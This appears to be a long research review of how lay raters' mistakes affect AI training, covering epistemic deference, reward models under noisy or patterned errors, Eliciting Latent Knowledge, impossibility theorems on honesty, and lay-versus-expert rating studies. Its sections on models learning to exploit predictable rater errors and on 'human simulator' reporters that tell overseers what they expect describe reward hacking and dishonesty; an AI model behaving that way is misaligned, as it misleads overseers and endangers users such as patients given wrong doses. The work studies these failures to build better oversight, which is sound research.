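The usual way to get an expert's verdict is to ask for it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a lay person can rationally believe a claim because she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. She may have none of the expert's evidence and be unable to gather, assess or even understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, Hardwig points out, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

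Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his problem. The rater came close to doing this when she took the leaflet, which was expert testimony about ordinary adults, and applied it on her own authority to a patient whose kidneys were failing.

On Hardwig's account, a lay person's reasons for trusting an expert support only the claim that the expert knows what she is talking about, and do not strengthen the case for what she says. A rater who passes on a pharmacologist's verdict therefore adds no support to it, and the company could have recorded the verdict directly by hiring the pharmacologist as a rater. Experts also rely on each other's verdicts. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a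 given number in it. Relying on others in this way works as long as somebody has the evidence and their verdict reaches the person who needs it.

Hardwig grants that someone who has no way of finding out who the experts are can't defer to them. A lay person who asks questions may catch a few quacks, but only the more obvious ones. Hardwig also grants that when the best experts disagree, a lay person has no rational way to choose between them and should suspend belief if she can, but a rater who has to mark one of two answers often can't.

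### Choosing between rival experts

Hardwig called a lay person's trust in experts blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful and looks for evidence that might guide that trust when two supposed experts disagree. His novice has no opinions about the subject that she is willing to rely on. A rater comparing two answers is in much the same position, but her rival experts are pieces of text, often from one model, so several of Goldman's five sources of evidence are useless to her.

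| Source of evidence | Two doctors who disagree | Two answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | Each can answer the other's points | Each may give reasons, but neither replies to the other |
| Agreement from other experts | Other doctors may side with one of them | The rater can look for it if she has time |
| Appraisals by experts, including credentials | Their training may differ | The same for both |
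| Interests and biases | One may have something to gain | The same for both |
| Track records | One may have been right more often | The same for both |

The last three can matter a lot when the sources differ. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may later become easy to check. For example, hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. A company could similarly tell raters how often a model had been right about past doses. That would give them a reason to trust the model in general, but not to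 prefer one of its answers to the other.

Arguments are more promising, because answer B gives a reason and answer A doesn't. However, the rater cannot check B's reason, which is that failing kidneys clear the drug slowly. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. He suggests that a novice who can't assess the arguments can sometimes still judge the experts by how they argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect polish or coaching. Two answers written separately contain no rebuttals, which is one reason researchers have experimented with debates between models. Choosing the answer that gives a reason would have led the rater to the correct one in this case, but a model can just as easily attach a plausible reason to a wrong dose.

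If the rater looks for agreement elsewhere, she needs to know whether her sources are independent. Goldman shows why with Bayes's rule, which says how far evidence should change a credence. For a hypothesis $H$ and two sources $X$ and $Y$ who both believe it, the strength of the evidence is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for each source's believing $H$, and $\neg H$ means that $H$ is false. Suppose each website she consults has an 80% chance of recommending the half dose if it is correct and a 20% chance if it isn't. One recommendation multiplies the odds by 4 and takes her from 50% to 80%. A second, independent recommendation multiplies them by 4 again and takes her to about 94%. But if the second site copies the first, it would agree whether or not the dose was right. The second fraction is then 1, and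 she stays at 80%. The same is true of a site that copies the first only some of the time, as long as it is equally likely to do so when the first is wrong.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds if the follower is no more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, but in practice the follower may be. Someone who chose carefully whom to follow provides some evidence that the person is worth following, while a website that automatically copies a leaflet provides no such evidence.

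Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using such criteria to tell good experts from bad ones takes expertise. Well-prepared debaters will look better than genuine experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Treating the number of experts who agree as evidence requires judging how independent their views are, and scientists constantly depend on one another for good reasons. Judging whether they defer to each other too much requires detailed knowledge of their field. People who reject mainstream climate science can accept that a consensus exists but attribute it to groupthink, and an outsider would struggle to show from the pattern of agreement alone that they are wrong.

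According to Levy, people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which works if the original trust was well placed. This seems true of the rater. If she already trusts her national health service, she can follow it to a dosing table and use that to give a sensible mark, but the same habits will lead her to unreliable sources if she trusts a wellness influencer instead. The criteria can therefore partly help some raters judge as experts would, but they don't give a starting point to a rater who doesn't know whom to trust.

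### Does the expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Suppose a pharmacologist tells the rater that B is correct, but A still looks better to the rater. On one view, known as preemption, the rater should set her own reasons aside. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes the philosopher Thomas Grundmann's 2021 claim that a person's own reasoning on such a question "is to be bracketed". The paper objects that this picture of experts and lay people is easily read as assuming a natural hierarchy of intelligence.

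The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Suppose the pharmacologist is right 90% of the time and the rater 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 42% of cases, and the pharmacologist is right in six out of seven of those. If the rater always follows the pharmacologist, 90% of her marks are right. If she sticks to her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, only 75% are right.

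Defenders of the rival total-evidence view say that she should add the expert's word to her own reasons, though not necessarily with equal weight. With the same figures, she should be about 86% confident in the pharmacologist's verdict when it conflicts with her own and about 93% confident when the two agree. On either view she marks what the pharmacologist says. The dispute affects how confident she should be, but it changes which of two answers she should choose only if her own reasons are strong enough to outweigh the expert's word.

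The two views roughly correspond to the two formal rules. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that builds on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, an excellent but slightly overconfident forecaster. When you learn that she puts rain at 75%, you put it at 70%. You would still rather bet with her probabilities than with your earlier ones, but your new figure would be best because it combines her forecast with what you know about her. Under Reflection, you would copy her 75%, and your own knowledge would add nothing.

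In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the dispute to AI systems that are more reliable than their users, and argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger in this case. An authority may have overlooked something the user knows, and it is easy to assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken everything into account. A community can also train its members to trust bad authorities, and an AI system shows fewer signs of trouble than a person who hesitates or contradicts herself. A user who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is also left with no reasons about the matter.

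Lange therefore defends a total-evidence view, on which the user should defer by default. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's tested domain, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. In practice, a preemptionist would act the same way in most cases.

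A lay rater would have trouble with the exceptions. She might notice that the question mentions an allergy and the system's answer ignores it. She is less likely to know whether dosing for failing kidneys falls within what anyone has tested. And if the system wrote both answers, she cannot choose between them by deferring to it.

### When a rating needs an expert behind it

Only some ratings require an expert. Of the three roles that Coyne distinguishes, two do not in themselves require expertise, and the third requires it only for some questions.

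| What the rating is for | Coyne's example | What qualifies the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' preferences | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Knowing what the designers want |
| Evidence of a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Knowing the community's views, or belonging to a representative sample of it |
| Evidence of a fact | Is the model right about a medication dose? | Being able to tell whether it is |
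| Authority to decide | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Belonging to a representative group whose decision the designers agree to accept |

The election example shows that a question's subject doesn't determine what its ratings are for. Who won the election is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks that deciding whether a model should take a stance calls for democratic input. A rater can take part in that decision without being an expert on elections.

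Coyne argues that raters may need to know pharmacology even if they are only extending a company's preferences. A designer may simply prefer whichever answers are correct. Raters can extend that preference only if they can tell which answers those are, so designers should select them for that ability and not for their feel for the company's tastes. Their ratings are then evidence about which answers are correct, even if the company describes them as extensions of its preferences.

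Asking the rater what pharmacologists believe, instead of what is true, would not help either. Her rating would then be evidence of pharmacologists' views, but she is not one of them, so she would have to be good at detecting their opinions from outside. She might be for a famous drug, since she may have heard what the profession thinks of it. But predicting what pharmacologists would say about an unusual dose in an unusual patient takes much the same knowledge as working out the dose.

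An answer usually raises several of these questions at once. Coyne notes that even helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and recommends that designers collect and process ratings of different qualities separately. When a lay rater can give only one mark and gives it to A partly for its clarity, that mark also counts in favour of A's wrong dose.

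## Formal models of training on judgements that may be wrong

One wrong mark about a kidney patient's dose has little effect on a model that learns from hundreds of thousands of marks. Whether many wrong marks do harm depends more on whether the model can predict them than on how many there are, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 medical questions. Each has two possible answers, one correct by the expert standard and one wrong. The model gives one answer, and a lay rater approves it if she prefers it to the other. She prefers the correct answer on 70% of the questions. The model can tell which answer is correct and can learn any pattern in her mistakes. Training makes approved answers more likely, so it tends to favour the way of answering that earns the most approvals.

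### Mistakes without a pattern

Suppose a judge marks answers to 1,000 questions and makes mistakes at random, with a 30% chance of preferring the wrong answer on any question. A model that always answers correctly would average 700 approvals, and one that always answers wrongly would average 300. Either total would typically vary by about 15 by chance. No strategy can average more than 700, because her mistakes can't be predicted from the questions. A model trained repeatedly on the same marks could memorise her roughly 300 mistakes, but that would not help it predict her verdict on a new question.

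Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how fast a model learns from random errors. They studied a common training method that generates several answers to a question, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, then in their simplest case

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta J \cdot \frac{p^2(1-p)^2}{s(p)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training steps and $s(p)$ is the spread of the scores. $J$ is the share of correct answers the rater approves minus the share of incorrect answers she approves, which for this rater is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

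The other quantities are all positive, so the direction of learning depends only on the sign of $J$. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear; if it is zero, the model drifts; and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When half the model's answers are wrong, it improves 40% as fast with this rater as with a perfect one. The slowdown gets worse later on. Near the end, ten times as much training cuts the share of wrong answers about a hundredfold with a perfect rater, but only about tenfold with this one.

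Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model to write Python programs while randomly corrupting its scores. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

Their theory also predicts that random errors don't change the accuracy a model eventually reaches, which is too optimistic in practice. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, the programs and models that score answers in place of people. They found that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The effect also varies between models. In one study they describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test when researchers reversed the scores on 40% of its training questions, and 76% when they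 reversed none. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a reversal rate of 30%, which is this rater's error rate.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Now suppose the rater is always right on 700 questions and always wrong on the other 300, which are all about patients with failing kidneys. For these patients she prefers the usual adult dose. She is still right on 70% of the questions, and a model that always answers correctly still earns 700 approvals. But a rater simulator, which gives whatever answer she would approve, now earns all 1,000.

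Averaging more marks from the same rater cannot remove that rater's systematic bias. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) makes the same point about averaging over more trials in reinforcement learning generally.

The two cases differ in a way that can be stated exactly. Let $x$ be everything the model can tell about a question, and let $a(x)$ be the chance that the rater approves the correct answer to a question of that kind. The correct answer then earns $a(x)$ approvals on average and the wrong one earns $1 - a(x)$. The wrong answer earns more whenever

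$$a(x) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Training rewards wrong answers if the model can recognise some kind of question that the rater gets wrong more often than right. Otherwise, no strategy gets more reward than answering correctly. When a question has more than two possible answers, the problem arises if the rater approves a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

This condition doesn't include the rater's overall accuracy. Over 1,000 questions, a rater who is right 95% of the time but always wrong on 50 recognisable questions gives 1,000 approvals to a simulator and 950 to a correct model. A rater who is right only 55% of the time, with random errors, gives 550 approvals to a correct model and 450 to one that is always wrong.

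Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers roughly fit this picture. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted predictable errors in a checker and varied how often they occurred. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker always approved wrong answers containing the trigger "python", the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the error occurred 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error, probably because a model that can solve about 86% of the tasks gains nothing from a trick that works half the time, though a model that could solve only 40% would benefit from it.

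The condition identifies which way of answering gets more reward, but a model still has to find that way during training. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has extended the theory of random errors to errors that a model can exploit, so there is no equation for how soon a model would start exploiting them.

### Leaving out the questions she gets wrong

A careful company might notice the problem and drop the 300 kidney questions. The rater is right on the remaining 700, so a model that answers correctly gets 700 approvals. A rater simulator also gets 700, because the answer she would approve is now always correct. The two models behave identically in training, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart. They differ after release, when someone asks about a patient with failing kidneys and the simulator recommends the usual dose.

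| Training | Always correct | Always wrong | Rater simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, random errors | 700 | 300 | 700 |
| 1,000 questions, wrong on the 300 about kidneys | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| The 300 kidney questions removed | 700 | 0 | 700 |

If the rater's errors are random, the best guess about the rater's verdict is always the correct answer. Training then favours correct answers over wrong ones, but it doesn't favour answering correctly over predicting the rater, which is the same tie that removing the questions leaves.

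The company also has to remove all the misleading questions. If it misses ten, the simulator wins 710 to 700. To find them all, the company has to know where the rater goes wrong, and she can't tell it that.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name and its standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow, and might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast video would still show a diamond, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering.

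The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude. They give the same answers in every simple case, but if the training data contains any human mistakes, the human simulator scores better.

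One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the person watching. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who secretly tampers with the camera and then records what really happened. In the medical example, this would mean putting 50 of the kidney questions back into training with a pharmacologist's verdicts. A correct model would then receive 750 approvals, and a model that simulates the lay rater would receive only 700.

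Christiano and colleagues answer that the model might instead learn to simulate a better-informed person. Such a model would still mislead people about anything that it understood and no human did. The objection is serious if the aim is to learn everything a superhuman system knows. It matters much less to a company that wants answers correct by the expert standard, since a good simulation of a well-informed pharmacologist is what it wants. Expert verdicts on some hard questions can therefore help this company more than they help the guardians of the diamond. The tie remains for any kind of question that neither the pharmacologist nor a reliable rater has marked.

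Christiano and colleagues also considered how many mistakes training could tolerate. They reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should do no harm. To reduce errors, they suggest penalising an answer only if a person is confident that another is better, having an AI critic point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking or discarding the few examples that most influence how the reporter behaves. They thought these methods promising, and saw a deeper obstacle in the fact that another reporter can score as well as the direct translator even on perfect data. A lay rater marking kidney doses makes mistakes far more often than 1 in 10,000, so her employer has to deal with both her errors and this tie.

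Designers might break the tie by penalising complicated or slow reporters, but Christiano and colleagues reply that simulating a person may be simpler and faster than translating everything the predictor has worked out. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict from outside, on the theory that a human simulator's answers would vary too little. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by picking at random among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the video.

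These counterexamples show that a remedy could fail but do not estimate how often. Christiano and colleagues looked for worst cases because they wanted a method that would keep working however capable AI systems became.

### The 2026 impossibility theorems

Five years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the informal argument into theorems. It used causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions, and diamonds for the score that training is meant to raise. Arrows between circles show causes, and an arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker can see.

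In the opening example, an AI system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports contain temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. In the diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine affects them, and from the measurements to the system's answer. There is no arrow from sunshine to the score, because the developers have no record of sunshine to check the answer against. Sunshine is latent for the developers, while the measurements are observable.

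A fact can be latent for a person even when they see exactly what the AI system sees. In another of their examples, a drone streams readings from its laser sensor to a human operator, but only the drone can work out the shape of nearby objects from them. Similarly, the rater can read the same patient notes as the model, and the correct dose is still latent for her.

In this framework, every fact has a unique name, a question consists of one of those names, and an answer gives a value. Friedl and colleagues state that questions refer unambiguously, in a language that developers and system share. They also assume that the system's picture of the world contains the same facts as the real one. "The correct dose" therefore means the correct dose to everybody, without any need for semantic deference. The failures they prove occur even under these assumptions.

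**Honest and truthful answers.** An answer is truthful if it matches the fact. It is honest if it is the value the system considers most probable, given what it has observed:

$$P_A(Y = y \mid i) \ge P_A(Y = y' \mid i) \quad \text{for every alternative } y'$$

Here $Y$ is the fact in question, $y$ is the answer, $i$ is what the system observes, and $P_A$ is the system's own probability. A football referee will occasionally be honest but wrong if he relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time, or if he ignores perfect assistants because he believes someone has bribed them. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two standards, honesty and truth, coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information (Theorem 4.1). If somebody can tell which answers are true, they can reward such a system for honesty by rewarding true answers.

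One formal model includes an evaluator for cases in which nobody can recognise a correct answer. She scores an answer 1 if it matches her own best guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is a system that answers with the evaluator's guess. It is the same as a rater simulator when the evaluator is a rater.

**Theorem 5.1** concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training. If $E$ is the evaluator's verdict on what the right answer is, her mistakes are learnable if, for some question,

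$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid i) \;\ne\; \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid i)$$

In words, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true, given what the system can observe. The rater who always prefers the usual dose for kidney patients meets this definition. In the 1,000-question example, the definition amounts to $a(x) < \tfrac{1}{2}$. By the theorem, when this definition is met, every system that performs optimally by the evaluator's scores is dishonest. The proof is that the best-scoring answer to such a question is the evaluator's guess, which a system that understands its environment does not consider the most probable answer.

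**Theorem 5.2** corresponds to training without the kidney questions. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. The goals of giving true answers and matching the evaluator therefore lead to the same best behaviour throughout training. If the training method does not favour any one of the systems that perform equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The labels do not determine how the model will judge code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

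According to the theorems, an optimal system is certain to be a simulator if the training judgements contain learnable mistakes, but there is only a risk of this if the judgements are all correct.

### How much the theorems rule out

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Once indifference is assumed, little remains to prove, because the evaluation simulator is one of the systems that perform perfectly in training. In the abstract, they state the result more broadly, saying that no method based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. The theorem itself doesn't cover a method that reliably favours honest systems over simulators with equal scores.

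Real training may well have such leanings. It starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text, adjusts it in small steps, and may reach some solutions much more easily than others. Experiments are needed to determine whether these leanings favour the expert standard. The theorem also gives no probabilities. A method that produced one simulator in every thousand attempts would fail the theorem's test, but it might still be useful to a company.

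Theorem 5.1 doesn't require indifference, but it applies only to systems that get the best possible score. A model won't exploit the rater's habit with kidney patients if it never learns that habit or if its training stops early. The proof also assumes that the answer doesn't change the fact in question. This is reasonable for a dose, but less so for a prediction about share prices, because the prediction might move the market.

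In both theorems the system can give only a single best guess. It cannot give a probability or try to persuade the evaluator with an explanation, as answer B did by mentioning the kidneys. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct picture of the world and lacks only information, an assumption they describe as overly optimistic. A rater who is mistaken about how kidneys work would do worse.

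### Working backwards from what the rater believed

Both theorems take the rater's verdict at face value. A company that knew what the rater believed when she gave her verdict could interpret it differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Anyone who knew that these viewers believed the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their approval as approval of grasping, and reward the robot for grasping.

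Lang and Forré assume that a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each with a weight. If $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$, $\lambda_k$ is how much of it is actually present and $\epsilon_k$ is how much of it she believes is present, then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_k \lambda_k w_k, \qquad \text{her score} = \sum_k \epsilon_k w_k$$

The weights are the same in both sums, so a company that knows her scores and her beliefs can try to solve for the weights and then apply them to the actual features.

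One of their examples concerns a person who reviews computer code and misses a security flaw. Here is a simplified version with invented scores.

| Program | What it has | What she believes it has | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works, simple | Works, simple | 5 |
| 2 | Works, security flaw | Works | 4 |
| 3 | Works, security flaw | Works, security flaw | −1 |

Suppose the company has shown her only the first two programs. It can infer that working is worth 4 and simplicity 1, but it can't infer how she values security flaws, because she has never believed she was looking at one. Her scores would be the same if she liked flaws. Once she has scored program 3, the company can work out that a flaw is worth −1 − 4 = −5. It can then correct the value of program 2 from 4 to −1, even though she never noticed its flaw.

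The general condition for this to work is that any change to the weights that leaves all her scores the same also leaves all the true values the same. This holds if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed she was seeing. She can therefore misjudge many cases, as long as she sometimes recognises each kind of problem.

This improves on taking her scores literally, but the company has to know which features she cares about, what she believed about everything she scored, and which features each outcome actually has. For code, the last requirement includes knowing which programs have security flaws.

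The requirement is especially awkward for the drug-dose rater. She cares whether the answer is correct by the expert standard, and she approved answer A because she believed it was. Working backwards from her mark would reveal that she values correctness, which her instructions already told her to do, but not that B is correct, because that is one of the facts the company has to supply. In the 1,000-question example, a company that knew exactly which 300 questions misled her could reverse her marks on them.

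Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the company know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that the company can use a substitute for the true account of her beliefs if the substitute can reproduce every pairing of values and scores that the true account allows. Her scores, interpreted through the substitute, must also leave no ambiguity about the values.

They suggest building the substitute from a highly capable AI model, whose internal representation of an outcome would stand in for the outcome's actual features. To represent the features the rater believes are there, the company might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. The company would fit the weights to this representation of the rater's beliefs, then apply them to the capable model's own representation. The model would thus supply the knowledge of pharmacology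 or computer security that the rater lacks.

Lang and Forré have not tested this, and they call the imitation of the rater's beliefs the most speculative part. Mistakes in that part could seriously misrepresent what the rater wants. If the model wrongly assumed that the reviewer had noticed the flaw in program 2, her score of 4 would count as evidence that she doesn't mind security flaws.

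## Comparisons of lay and expert judgements of the same answers

Lay raters' mistakes can misdirect training if they follow a pattern, but mostly slow it down if they are random. Finding out what mistakes real raters make requires comparing their judgements with experts'. Several research groups have had lay people and specialists judge the same material. Most wanted to know whether people trust AI too much or whether online workers make good annotators, so the evidence about patterns of error tends to be in the details of their results.

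### Skilled outsiders with a search engine

Results on GPQA, a science test released in 2023, suggest that having plenty of time and being able to look things up doesn't help lay raters much with hard questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the test's 448 four-option questions and tried to make them impossible to look up. Skilled people from outside the field, with unrestricted web access, spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% without the questions they later recognised as flawed.

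Choosing the right answer from four is a direct test of recognition, and the outsiders did little better than chance. But their average score doesn't show what sort of mistakes they made. A score of 34% could come from people who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest, or from people who were often drawn to the same tempting wrong option. Training on the first group's choices would still favour correct answers, while training on the second group's would often favour the tempting ones. The gap between specialists and outsiders is probably smaller for ordinary questions, because the specialists wrote these to be hard for outsiders.

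Models have long scored higher than the outsiders. When the test came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a table of results from September, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the top scores are close to the maximum. If an outsider and one of the top models disagree about a Diamond question, the outsider is usually wrong.

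### Answers to patients' questions

Medical advice is closer to the drug-dose example. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues released *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* in 2024, and the journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers, which the researchers sorted into high and low accuracy. They ran three experiments with about 100 lay people each. In the second, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

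| Lay people's judgement | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Own understanding of the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The 87% is only roughly a false positive rate. An answer counted as inaccurate even if most of the physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that an AI wrote the answers. In a separate comparison, physicians who knew the source graded AI answers lower than doctors' answers, while six who didn't know found no significant difference. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been better than their grades.

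Lay people approved accurate answers eight percentage points more often than inaccurate ones. This difference may be due to chance, since the significant difference that Shekar and colleagues report is between accurate AI answers and doctors' answers. If it is real and the raters' errors are random, training on their judgements would still improve a model, but slowly. By the equation that Rad and colleagues derived, a model that is wrong half the time would improve about 14% as fast as it would with perfect raters.

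There is also some sign of a pattern, since people found AI answers easier to understand than doctors' answers whether or not the AI was accurate, and a model can learn to be easy to understand. Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in length, sentiment or a standard readability score, so it isn't clear what readers were responding to. People judged the answers one at a time, so we also can't tell from the results whether they would choose a clear wrong answer over a less clear correct one, as the drug-dose rater did.

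Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, made a similar comparison with newer models. They took 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit, and had three models answer each one. Ten lay people and five physicians rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
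|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as favourable to all three models, with little separation, but only the trustworthiness ratings are that close. Lay people ranked the models on clear steps to take in the same order as the physicians ranked them on accuracy, and on ease of understanding in the reverse order. Training on the ratings for clear steps could therefore move a company's model towards the physicians' favourite, and training on the ratings for ease of understanding could move it away.

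Among ChatGPT-5's answers, those that physicians rated more accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand (correlation −0.37). This is the study's clearest sign of an error that a model could exploit. However, it is based on only 30 answers and is one of 45 such correlations, about two of which would look significant by chance.

The correlation between lay trust and medical accuracy was 0.03 for ChatGPT-5, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. Both groups' ratings were so noisy that even if their underlying judgements agreed perfectly, the correlation would be only about 0.5. Lay trust therefore followed accuracy about as closely as it could for Gemini and hardly at all for the other two. Lay trust also correlated with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency, at 0.50 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.45 for Gemini, so lay people may be able to notice whether an answer is logically consistent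 even if they can't check its facts.

The lay participants were never asked about accuracy. Their instructions explained trustworthiness with the question "Does it sound reliable and believable?", which is close to the opposite of what the drug-dose instruction requires. Lay people might have done better if they had been trying to judge the answers as a physician would.

### Empathy and the benefit of the doubt

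Lay errors look more clearly systematic in a study of emotional support. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. Three experts and a larger number of online workers rated the conversations on 21 measures, such as how far the helper validated the other person's emotions. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Small disagreements lower it less than large ones.

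The median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between experts and workers. (Kumar and colleagues give 0.20 for the latter in their discussion, but the median of the 21 values they list is 0.33.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 with the experts after seeing a few examples, so the text contained enough information to allow much closer agreement with the experts than the workers achieved.

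The workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. Some of their ratings also reversed the experts' judgement, which, unlike adding a point to every score, can change which of two replies comes out ahead. In one set of conversations, the experts judged some replies, such as "Yea, we all wish things were different", to be dismissive. In 48% of these cases, at least one worker thought the reply was validating or showed understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in that way. The set contains only 50 conversations, so the percentage is imprecise.

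Kumar and colleagues suspect that the workers gave helpers credit for meaning well. If so, a model trained on their ratings could learn to sound well-meaning without responding to what the person had said. The workers had had an hour of training for one set of conversations, and the researchers could average several workers' ratings for another. Despite these usual remedies, the workers still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, as one would expect if the workers shared a bias.

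It is less clear that the experts were right. In one set, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. The workers' ratings matched these recipients' ratings more closely than the experts' did on six of nine measures, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues think the workers and the recipients may both have inflated their scores out of politeness. If they did not, a company building a model to comfort people might reasonably prefer the recipients' standard to the experts'.

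### Ratings without a settled judgement

All of these comparisons assume that a rating expresses an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't. People have long been known to answer survey questions on which they have no view, and to answer differently when asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two public collections of ratings. In one of them, a person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

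In the first collection, people's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. In the second, where people rated how harmful a request to an AI was, scores differed by that much in 36% of the pairs, although some of those pairs differed in meaning. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

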